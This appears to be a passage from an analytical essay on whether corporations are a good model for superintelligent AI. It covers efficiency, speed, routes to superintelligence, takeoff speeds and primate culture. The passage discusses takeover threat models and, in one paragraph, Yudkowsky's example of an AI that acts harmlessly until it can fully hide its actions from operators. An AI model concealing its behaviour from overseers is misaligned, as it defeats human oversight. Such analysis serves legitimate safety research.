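Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* extends this idea to any agent whose options people cannot fully survey. The extreme case is an agent that knows relevant facts that people don't. For example, somebody in the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house.

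Companies do not generally surprise us in this way, because the people who run them think of the same sorts of plans that outsiders can. Arbital makes an exception for firms whose researchers know something secret about their field, which probably covers many companies with laboratories, though only on narrow subjects. Surprise is also weak evidence of ability, because a program can baffle people by searching where they would not look, even if it is less competent than they are.

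Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives a more exact standard for forecasts. It defines an agent as *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because it could have made the same correction itself. The nearest familiar example is the price of a heavily traded share, since hardly anybody can reliably predict how it will move over the next month.

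Companies do not meet this standard, though their share prices may. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns that executives made over ten years. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the actual return 80 per cent of the time, but the ranges did so only 36 per cent of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms. Anyone who knew of this overconfidence could have improved the forecasts by widening the ranges.

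These were the forecasts of individual executives, and a firm that pooled its employees' knowledge might do better. Some firms have tried this with internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company. The markets' average squared error was as much as 25 per cent lower than that of the firms' own experts, which makes the typical error about 13 per cent smaller. Businesses have nevertheless been slow to adopt these markets, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes their record inside companies as mixed. Firms therefore forecast worse than they could, but this is partly a failure of management, since in these three cases the employees already had the better information.

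Arbital applies a similar standard to strategy. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its plan always serves its goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. A modern chess program has this property relative to an ordinary player, who should assume that any odd-looking move is a good one. People don't assume the same about companies' decisions. When a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had thought a mistake for years, its share price commonly rises. According to Arbital, the mistake persisted because the investors had no way to make money by correcting it.

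Arbital goes further and judges that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executives. This is an impression not backed by measurements, and it may be biased because the news covers companies that follow their chief executive into a disaster but misses those whose staff quietly talk the chief executive out of one.

Efficiency is also too strict a test of danger. One reader commented that it is sufficient for many of the things people worry about but necessary for almost none of them, and Arbital's own list of thresholds also describes it as not necessary. The reply was that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and that it separates superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations". It does separate them, but an army can win a war despite blunders that ordinary observers could have pointed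 out, and an AI system that made foreseeable mistakes might still be too powerful to stop.

### Self-improvement and speed

According to Arbital, companies show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run prediction markets, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A more basic obstacle is that a company's thinking happens mostly in its employees' brains, which it cannot redesign. It can rewrite its procedures, but in Arbital's view this tends to produce more bureaucracy rather than better executives.

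Benthall's point that organisations also buy computers and AI research is stronger now that AI agents can do some employees' work. But as a company improves itself this way, it relies less on people and becomes less like the human organisations whose history was supposed to be reassuring. Miles avoids this complication by assuming that corporations do not use AI at all.

Firms don't think faster than their members. AISafety.info notes that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move. Miles explains this using the distinction in computer networking between *throughput*, which is how much a system gets through in a given time, and *latency*, which is how long a single item takes. A disk full of data sent by post has high throughput, since it can carry an enormous amount, but also high latency, since the first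 byte takes days to arrive. Firms similarly get through a vast amount of work, but they cannot react faster than the people who must read reports and approve decisions.

Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why firms are relatively controllable, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. If he is right, the fact that firms have not taken over is evidence about powerful agents that react at human speed, and software need not be that slow.

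### What a digital mind could do

Arbital compares firms with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Genewein and colleagues tabulate the advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. They are comparing AI with individual people more than with firms, but most of their entries match something in Arbital's list.

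| Advantage | Arbital | Genewein and colleagues | Nearest equivalent in a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Thinks and acts faster than people or firms can react | More computing power speeds up thinking; models already read several books in seconds | More staff, each thinking at the usual speed |
| Exact copying | Adds perfectly cooperative copies as hardware allows | Copies include memories as well as code; owners can pause and restore them | Hiring and training |
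| Sharing experience | No separate entry | Copies can replay one another's experience or pool what they learn from it | Meetings, manuals and reports |
| Larger single minds | One big brain for problems that a committee cannot solve | Far larger working memory | None |
| Access to its own algorithms | Can improve its own thinking at a low level | No entry in the table, though people know an AI system's full code | New procedures and reorganisations |

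Some of these advantages already exist. Language models have memorised large parts of the internet, and their owners run many copies of them. Others are partly conjecture. Two copies begin with the same code and memories, but to be "perfectly cooperative" they must also keep the same goals after working on different tasks. Genewein and colleagues caution that observing a record of somebody else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide well. Access to code is also less useful than it sounds, because most of what a modern AI system has learned is stored in billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand.

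Digital minds may also have weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's argument that people communicate so slowly that they have to build deep internal models of the world and of one another. A machine that can send and receive everything may never form such models because it may not need them. Training on human writing seems to provide some of what is missing, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

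Speed is the easiest of these advantages to quantify. A scenario on Arbital has two AI projects, one two months behind the other. If the leading project's system begins to think 1,000 times faster than a person, it does 60,000 days' worth of thinking in 60 days, or about 164 years' worth. Even at ten times human speed, the margin that Genewein and colleagues suggest, it does twenty months' worth. A firm could get the same total as the faster system by putting a thousand people on the problem for 60 days. But if each step depends on the one before, they can't divide the work, and they will get no further than 60 days of consecutive thinking allows, while the machine will have done 164 years' worth.

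The advantage is much smaller if the work involves waiting as well as thinking. Let $f$ be the fraction of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let $k$ be how many times faster the machine thinks. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

With $k = 1{,}000$ and half the time spent on thinking, the project runs just under twice as fast, so the two-month lead yields about four months of ordinary progress. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of the time, it runs about 91 times as fast and the lead yields about fifteen years of progress. Grace gives medicine as an example of a field where thinking is not the main bottleneck. Arbital's example works only if AI research is almost entirely thinking or the machine finds ways to avoid the waiting.

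### The property that firms lack

The replies to Grace and to Chiang address each of the differences Grace suggested: firms' human staff, their lack of coherence and their limited ability.

Arbital argues that even a tobacco company consists entirely of people who would object to becoming paperclips. Its managers also have their own interests. Managers who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company.

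Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex suggests that a company's human workforce may prevent it from killing everyone without preventing lesser harms. Alexander attacks Chiang's logic but agrees that corporations and superintelligent AI would resemble each other in some ways. He writes that Facebook's employees know that people value meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

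Alexander expects that a superintelligence would similarly know what people value and not care. That would answer Chiang's question about why such a clever machine would not reconsider its plan, since it could understand an objection without being moved by it. But Alexander's post gives little reason to expect that anyone will build such a machine. When a reader complained about this, he replied that he would respond to an argument on that point if Chiang made one, and linked to a longer essay of his own.

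On coherence, Arbital notes that directors and employees will not go to literally any lengths to keep their company alive. This is true, but it unfairly compares actual companies with an imaginary machine that Arbital has defined as having one goal and unlimited determination. That definition cannot resolve Grace's doubt that the AI systems people actually build will be so single-minded.

Replying to Grace in 2022, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue mainly that firms' ability is limited. They see no clear way for a corporation to become more powerful than humanity, because it contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its goals, and they waste a lot of effort through poor coordination. AI systems can grow well past these limits. Jenner and Treutlein also give up the claim that an AI slightly better than the best human would be dangerous, and argue instead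 that people will keep building more capable systems, partly because their rivals have them. For example, if one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs a better system to win. They think some system will eventually be able to overpower everybody.

The point about size works well for firms, since even the largest private employers have only around two million staff, or about one in four thousand of the world's people. It works less well for states. China and India each contain about a sixth of humanity, so poor coordination has to explain more in their case. But no state can manufacture a billion experienced adults, whereas the number of AI systems depends on hardware and efficiency. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends continued for another ten years, then for every AI instance that can run today, there could be more instances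 than there are people alive. They stress that these growth rates are very uncertain.

One way to tell whether a human firm differs from a superhuman machine in kind or only in degree is to ask whether the firm could remove the difference by spending more. A firm can buy better forecasts, better strategists and better ways of sharing knowledge, so it falls short in those areas only by degree, but it can't buy faster human thought, a bigger human brain or an exact copy of an experienced engineer. Access to one's own algorithms is harder to classify, because it is a difference of kind only if the machine understands itself well enough to use that access. Differences of degree can still be decisive, but anyone who claims that they are has to show how large they are.

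The answer to Grace's question is therefore that AI systems can grow in number, speed and ability without the limits that human members place on a firm. If a catastrophe requires more capability than any human organisation can reach, these limits explain why firms have not caused one. But this answer also moves the threshold for danger from the ability of the best person to that of humanity as a whole, and it does not show that AI will get from one to the other quickly. Jenner and Treutlein say they are arguing about what happens eventually, not when. One reader objected that the threshold will keep rising as people learn to control AI, possibly with the help of other AI systems. One of the two agreed in part, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it.

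## The view that AI could overtake humanity without a jump

Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace does not depend on a leap. Someone who accepts it can agree that people, firms and AI systems lie on one continuum, expect AI to move up it gradually, and still expect AI to end up above every human organisation. On this third view, steady progress may make a sudden overtaking unlikely, and the continuum argument's only mistake is to take that progress as a reason to think that AI will stop below us.

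### A corporation as a milestone

The definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use gives this view a yardstick. To qualify, a machine must do better within a year than a corporation-sized group of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 years of work over the ten years.

A superintelligence must outperform humanity in virtually every field, so a program that is superhuman only at Go does not qualify. In each field, it has to beat the best that humans can offer, whether that is a group of the ideal size or one outstanding person. This covers both of Grace's kinds of task. Where abilities add up, as in designing airliners, a superintelligence has to beat Boeing, and where only the best person counts, as in inventing theories, it has to beat Einstein.

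The definition makes the large organisation a milestone for AI. Human-level AI is near the median person. Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches human experts in every field, without exceeding them, between human-level AI and superintelligence. The large corporation and the entire research field rank above that system, and AIXI, the theoretical maximum, is far above them. The premise that firms outrank individuals now only describes how far AI has to go after it passes a single person, so it no longer offers the reassurance it was supposed to.

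Passing this milestone would not amount to overtaking humanity. Tens of thousands of experts are a tiny part of the world, and real firms will have AI of their own, not just the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They preferred the looser one, partly because people would still have to use such a system to get results that people find worthwhile. The stricter definition seems more relevant to an argument about power, since it describes the point at which human help adds almost nothing to what the system can do.

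Nobody could easily tell when AI had passed either threshold. Testing the looser one directly would take tens of thousands of experts a decade. Genewein and colleagues admit that people might not recognise a superintelligence, particularly if they gave it only mundane tasks.

### Four routes from human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. Developers can follow all of them at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

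Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It is the only route with a track record to extrapolate from, and performance has often improved along fairly smooth curves. Some abilities did seem to appear abruptly as models grew, but at least some of those jumps may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A gradual improvement at each step can then raise the score sharply. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will solve about 11 per cent of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will solve about 60 per cent.

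A new paradigm would be a different basic way of building AI, such as a new architecture or training method. Genewein and colleagues think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict and are likely to arrive when the current method stops improving.

The route through collectives matters most to the continuum argument because it doesn't require any single AI to become a genius. If individual models stall at human level while computing power keeps growing, their owners can run millions of copies and organise them into companies or markets. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. Such a group could also avoid some of the bureaucracy that slows human firms. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to 50,000 employees, but an AI chief executive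 could, more or less literally, talk to all of them.

It is less clear that copies can supply variety. Human groups gain partly from dividing up the work and partly from combining people who know different things. Copies of one model can divide up the work, but Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a group of similar models can gain from combining different knowledge. They write that the gains in today's AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They conclude only that large enough groups of human-level AI systems would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense".

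On the last route, AI systems improve AI. They might write better code or design better chips, and they can also produce better training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, used search to find better moves than its neural network suggested on its own, trained the network on the results and repeated the process. Division of labour can also reinforce itself. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, whatever books he had. Loops like these might keep accelerating or might level off, as AlphaZero's gains eventually did, and there is no precedent on which to base a forecast.

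On all four routes, research gets harder as the field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people took decades. But if AI systems could do the research, and effective computing power (better algorithms as well as more hardware) kept growing about tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months, though the experiments would still take time.

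Genewein and colleagues forecast, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before human level or continue from human level to a weak form of superintelligence "relatively smoothly". They think it would take several hard obstacles at once to stop AI at exactly the human level. "Smoothly" here means without getting stuck, not necessarily slowly. They think AI could plausibly pass through human level and into superintelligence within a decade or two. The forecast leaves out an intelligence explosion, which they cannot rule out and which could make the transition quite rapid.

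They therefore think a series of large changes to society is more likely than the single change commonly expected when AI reaches human level. These changes would come as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. They would probably come at different times, because AI systems are better at some things than others and some fields can move faster. For example, mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written, but researchers running a drug trial have to wait for results from patients.

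### Counting artificial researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

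They imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. If that number grew 25-fold a year, the AIs would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months and its eight billion people in about three and a half years. At fivefold growth a year, the rate in their conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human research effort, it would take about three years to pass the number of human researchers and seven to pass the world's population.

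In this scenario, the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year, or about 31 per cent a month, and no month stands out. A month before they matched human researchers in number, they would already be about three-quarters as numerous. By AI Impacts' definition there is no discontinuity, because growth stays on trend. Yet if a government started work on a law when AI researchers were one-hundredth as numerous as human ones, and took four years to pass it, AI researchers would outnumber humanity by the time it passed.

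Output grows more slowly than the number of workers, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the rate of discovery rises with the number of researchers $S$ as $S^{0.75}$, so a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only about thirty times as fast. They also account for the easiest ideas running out first, but still expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

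The count may also understate AI's progress, since it holds each worker's ability fixed. Developers could use the same gains to run fewer but cleverer systems, which would be better for many purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Kasparov's victory over "the World", in which tens of thousands of opponents were no substitute for one stronger player. But the same example suggests that eight billion AI researchers of ordinary expert ability might outnumber humans and still not outthink the best of them on problems that cannot be divided up. The count is therefore a good guide only to research that can be done in parallel.

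### Slightly worse machines come first

An older argument, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI. The very powerful AI would produce economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so it would already have transformed the world by the time the incredibly powerful AI arrived.

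Christiano made this precise with a prediction about the world economy. In a slow takeoff, world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output has been growing by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year.

Even a "slow" takeoff could take only a few years. If growth rose from 3 per cent to 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent in successive years, and output doubled the year after that, the takeoff would count as slow, even though annual growth had gone from 3 to 100 per cent in five years. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to be a matter of years, not decades. He also pointed out that in a slow takeoff AI has large effects *sooner*, because they begin before superintelligence arrives.

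Tom Davidson's model of the takeoff also shows AI advancing quickly without a jump. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

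Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will come first but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. He also thinks that regulation and habit will keep early AI from transforming the economy. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. He therefore expects economic growth to stay near its old trend until a system can get around such obstacles.

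The record so far supports half of Christiano's argument. Weaker language models did come before stronger ones, and companies sold them at each stage. But AI can now do work that would take skilled programmers months, while world output is growing nowhere near 19 per cent a year. This does not refute him, since he was predicting what will happen before the economy doubles in a single year. But it suggests that AI can become much more capable before it has a comparable effect on the economy, so anyone relying on economic growth as a warning sign may get less warning than Christiano expected.

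### Where the other two views would object

People who hold the gradual view agree with those who compare AI with organisations that groups can far exceed their members, that a machine slightly cleverer than the best human could not overpower everyone, and that the important comparison is with large groups. Grace could still object that the gradual view counts AI workers as if they were all on one side. A firm that rents a million AI researchers becomes more capable, but its rivals can rent a million too. Genewein and colleagues do not answer this, because they assume that developers will solve the problem of making AI do what people intend. Their forecast is about ability and leaves open whether superintelligence would overtake people or work for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about both outcomes, since whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to take over.

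The gradual view concedes two points to the critics who deny that a firm is a superhuman mind: AI can escape the limits of human staff, and the history of firms is a poor guide to where AI will stop. These critics would object mainly to the claim that AI's rise will be smooth. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, in one place, once somebody discovers a fairly simple core of intelligence that current methods lack. It offers the human brain as proof that such a thing is possible.

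MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures give a rough idea of how large that jump could be. They estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood, and that better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for training about threefold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about ten and a half years. A discovery that closed it all at once would be a discontinuity of about ten years' progress, around the size at which AI Impacts begins to call such jumps rare. The historical record suggests this is unlikely, though such jumps have happened. A discovery that closed only half the gap (on a logarithmic scale) would be a jump of about five years, like the one in computer chess. Genewein and colleagues can't rule out such a discovery either, since they say that paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict.

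## Whether power rises smoothly with ability

The gradual view mostly describes how ability $a$ may rise over time. Whether power rises as smoothly depends on the curve $P(a)$, whose shape varies by activity.

### Winning a contest

Chess has a precise formula for turning a lead in ability into victories. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is $d$ points above an opponent's has an expected score per game of

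$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players have $d = 0$ and expect half a point each. For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so the stronger player expects $1/1.56$, or about 64 per cent of the points. A lead of 400 points gives $1/1.1$, or about 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 gives $1/1.01$, or about 99 per cent.

This curve has no jumps, but it is much steeper in the middle than at the ends. When two players are about equal, gaining 100 rating points raises a player's score by about 14 percentage points, but going from a lead of 700 to a lead of 800 raises it by less than one percentage point. A program that gained 50 points a year against an opponent whose rating stayed fixed would take eight years to go from scoring 24 per cent to scoring 76 per cent, and another twelve to reach 99 per cent.

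The chance of winning rises even more steeply with ability when a contest has many rounds. If two players never draw, a player with a 100-point rating lead who wins 64 per cent of games will win about 93 per cent of 25-game matches. If the winner of the match takes the whole prize, a lead of 100 points is worth nearly as much as a lead of 800.

The Elo formula for chess is weak evidence about how ability translates into world power. Elo ratings are calculated from results, so the link between rating and victory is partly true by definition, and the formula does not measure how much extra thought or knowledge a player needs to gain 400 points. Chess players also start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good amateur.

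In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace makes a similar point about resources. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and AI systems may be short of all of these. She distinguishes two claims. The first is that if Charlotte has more overall control than David today, her share will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte is merely cleverer than David, her share will grow even though he has more of everything else. Grace doubts both, and the fear that a clever newcomer will gain power depends on the second.

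The formula also depends only on the difference between the players. If both gain 400 points, neither wins more often than before. Grace imagines a future in which more persuasive advertisements meet more resistant customers, and brilliant artificial prosecutors face brilliant artificial defence lawyers. Machines could be vastly better than people at such contests and still get no more out of them than people did. So power in contests is very sensitive to a lead in ability but changes little when everyone improves equally.

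### Making something useful

Production usually works differently. Suppose a delivery firm's routes are 5 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and new software cuts the excess to 2.5 per cent. By one reasonable measure the firm now plans its routes twice as well, but its vans drive only about 2.4 per cent less, and even perfect planning would cut their driving by less than 5 per cent.

The firm has as little room to improve as the fork designers in Grace's example. She says there is similarly little room to improve at solving Rubik's cubes reliably and getting calories out of fuel.

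Complicated tasks can also leave little room to improve on human performance. Grace thinks AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors grow. If errors doubled every two days, halving the error in the starting measurements would extend the useful forecast by two days, and cutting it a thousandfold would extend the forecast by only about twenty.

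Other tasks leave a lot of room to do better than people. Grace lists work where doing the same thing twice as fast is twice as good and thinking time limits the speed, and work that people do by roundabout methods. For example, she notices that she thinks about a national economy mostly by using her intuitions about water. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps foreseeable that calculators would far outperform them at arithmetic.

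Superhuman arithmetic did not make calculators powerful, and even people with a talent for arithmetic gain little from it. Grace guesses that people who are good at mental arithmetic buy cheaper groceries and make better rough estimates, but do no better at large financial decisions, because anyone making one can take a minute to find a calculator. An ability brings less power when others can easily get the same result with a tool.

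Whether an activity is a contest or production often depends on who else is involved. If a customer gives all its business to the cheapest carrier, the delivery firm's saving of 2.4 per cent may win it the entire contract. The firm's planning has improved by the same amount whether or not it is competing for a contract. It is therefore hard to say in general how much power an AI system would gain from being somewhat better than people, because that depends on how many of its activities are contests.

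### Thresholds

Some goals are out of reach until ability passes a certain level, so gradual improvement can lead to a sudden gain. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve gradually for years before one can reach the next island.

AI Impacts thinks such jumps should be rarer than they seem, because people can see a valuable threshold coming and will pay to cross it early. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun would become a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, and would charge accordingly. Bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts is unsure how well the evidence supports this, though the theory seems to fit nuclear weapons, which were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

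The argument makes sense for prices but is less helpful for understanding power. An army that paid a hundred times as much for its guns still has the guns, and in 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, whatever each bomb had cost. In addition, spending can make progress toward a threshold more gradual only if people know where the threshold is.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example. An hour before the reactor in a Chicago squash court sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but it was not nearly as useful. If each split atom causes an average of 0.99 further splits, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 23,000 after a thousand rounds. Raising that average by 2 per cent, to 1.01, makes the reaction grow about 21,000-fold over the same number of rounds.

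His example for AI is concealment. A system that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because the other 5 per cent would give it away. Once it was certain of hiding everything, it would no longer have that reason, so its behaviour might change all at once even if its ability to hide had improved smoothly. The reasoning seems right for a system that wants to do something its operators would stop, but that a system would want this is a separate claim.

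Even though thresholds exist, AI may not meet an important one. The obvious candidate is the human level, because people do most of the world's work, and a machine that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better might suddenly replace them. AI Impacts replies that people differ in skill and that machines compare better with them on some tasks than on others, so machines don't become competitive at a single point.

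That reply works when the benefits of separate tasks add up. If AI overtakes people at a hundred equally valuable tasks, one after another, its contribution rises in steps of 1 per cent. The reply does not work for a goal that needs all hundred tasks. A company that can automate 99 of the 100 jobs in a supply chain still depends on whoever does the last one, who can go on strike. Managing without human help also requires every necessary task to be covered, so an AI system could become steadily more useful to its owners and, for most of that time, come no closer to being able to do without them.

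### Chimpanzees and humans

The most popular evidence for a steep $P(a)$ is the human species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lays out the usual reasoning that humans, rather than other animals, control the world mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. On this reasoning, if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and AI will be such a species.

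The comparison is relevant to a sudden leap because so little seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Their lineages split only a few million years ago, a short time for evolution. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of their environmental impact, and he asked where to find the chimpanzees whose spaceships get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

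The 95 per cent is a figure of speech, since nobody has measured brain technology. Human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes, so the gap is considerable on the most obvious physical measure. But humans are far more than three times as powerful as the great apes.

AI Impacts lists as a counterargument that intelligence does not seem to bring dominance among other animals. Elephants are much cleverer than moths but do not rule them. This counts against the idea that power rises with every gain in ability, but it does not show that power rises gradually. If large differences in intelligence bring no dominance from moths up to elephants and apes, and a further difference then brings control of the planet, $P(a)$ stays flat for a long stretch and then rises abruptly. Avoiding that conclusion requires explaining human success by something other than more of the same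 ability.

Christiano's explanation, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length and assesses, is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees' survival depends on skills that have little to do with building things, doing science or accumulating culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. Natural selection does not favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the group. Once circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, they could improve very fast.

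AI companies, by contrast, try to make every version of their systems more useful. Christiano argues that they would make the simple improvements along the way, so usefulness would rise fairly steadily. AI Impacts infers from the same idea that someone who had bred animals for human-like success should have been able to produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did what humans do, only somewhat worse.

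Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear power stations either. It shaped their brains for chipping hand-axes and outwitting one another, but those brains turned out to be general enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics. This shows that a modest addition to a design can make a huge number of new activities possible at once. AI developers select for different things than evolution did, but they could still come across such an addition.

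*Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that people may be no better than evolution at noticing what they are missing. AI researchers neglected neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. According to the essay, someone who had never seen cultural learning probably would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Developers often train AI on whatever they can measure and hope that broader abilities follow, which is more like evolution than Christiano's contrast suggests. The essay gives about a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about a 30 per cent chance that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI.

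Those numbers are guesses, as the essay states. Both sides accept that a trait can change power enormously once it appears, which narrows their disagreement. Christiano claims that if developers are paid for that trait from the beginning, they will get weak versions of it first.

### What small children can do

Perhaps the trait was a talent for learning from others rather than greater individual intelligence. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), the best-known test of this idea, compared two hypotheses. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, small children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for absorbing culture, children should do better on social tasks but not on physical ones, at least before they have learned much from the people around them.

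The researchers gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward as its container moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution somebody had just demonstrated, follow a person's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

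| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did not differ overall in the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better with the stick and at adding quantities together, while children were better at some tasks that required judging causes before acting. In the social tasks, children were about twice as successful as either ape. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start out with a specialised set of social skills that lets them acquire everything else.

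The result is less decisive than the table suggests. The apes had to read the gaze and gestures of another species, while the children had to read those of their own. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compares toddlers with much more experienced animals. The battery may also not distinguish levels of ability very finely. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable with those of the apes. If a test hardly distinguishes baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children on half of it does not prove that their abilities are equal.

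*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also objects that a present-day difference need not be the original cause. Wolves and chihuahuas differ greatly in temperament today, but nobody thinks chihuahuas arose because their ancestors had unused loyalty. Human children may be good at absorbing culture because their ancestors had already lived with a lot of it for a very long time.

### How knowledge accumulates

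A model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich shows how culture could produce a leap without any change in individual brains. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* explains that, in the model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a learner stumbles on an improvement, which everybody else can then copy. Suppose one learner in a thousand finds an improvement. In a group of 100, the chance that anyone improves the skill in a given generation is under 10 per cent, so the skill tends to decay. In a group of 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent.

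Accurate copying matters as well. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that if each person has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copying lasts half as long on average as it does with a 95 per cent chance (about ten steps rather than twenty). The closer copying gets to perfect, the more each small gain in accuracy lengthens the chain.

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) tested whether groups can build what individuals cannot. Students had 45 minutes to combine six basic resources into tools and use them to carve a virtual totem pole. Most of the 209 possible first combinations were useless, and a player needed at least eight discoveries to produce the first log. Some students worked alone, while others could see their group's discoveries and how to reproduce them.

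18 per cent of the people working alone built a totem, compared with 70 per cent of those in groups of three and 87 per cent of those in groups of six. The best of the 60 people working alone scored 1,250 points, and 70 per cent of the people in groups of six scored at least that many. When members of a group of six could see one another's tools but not the recipes, they did only about half as well, and none of them beat the best person working alone.

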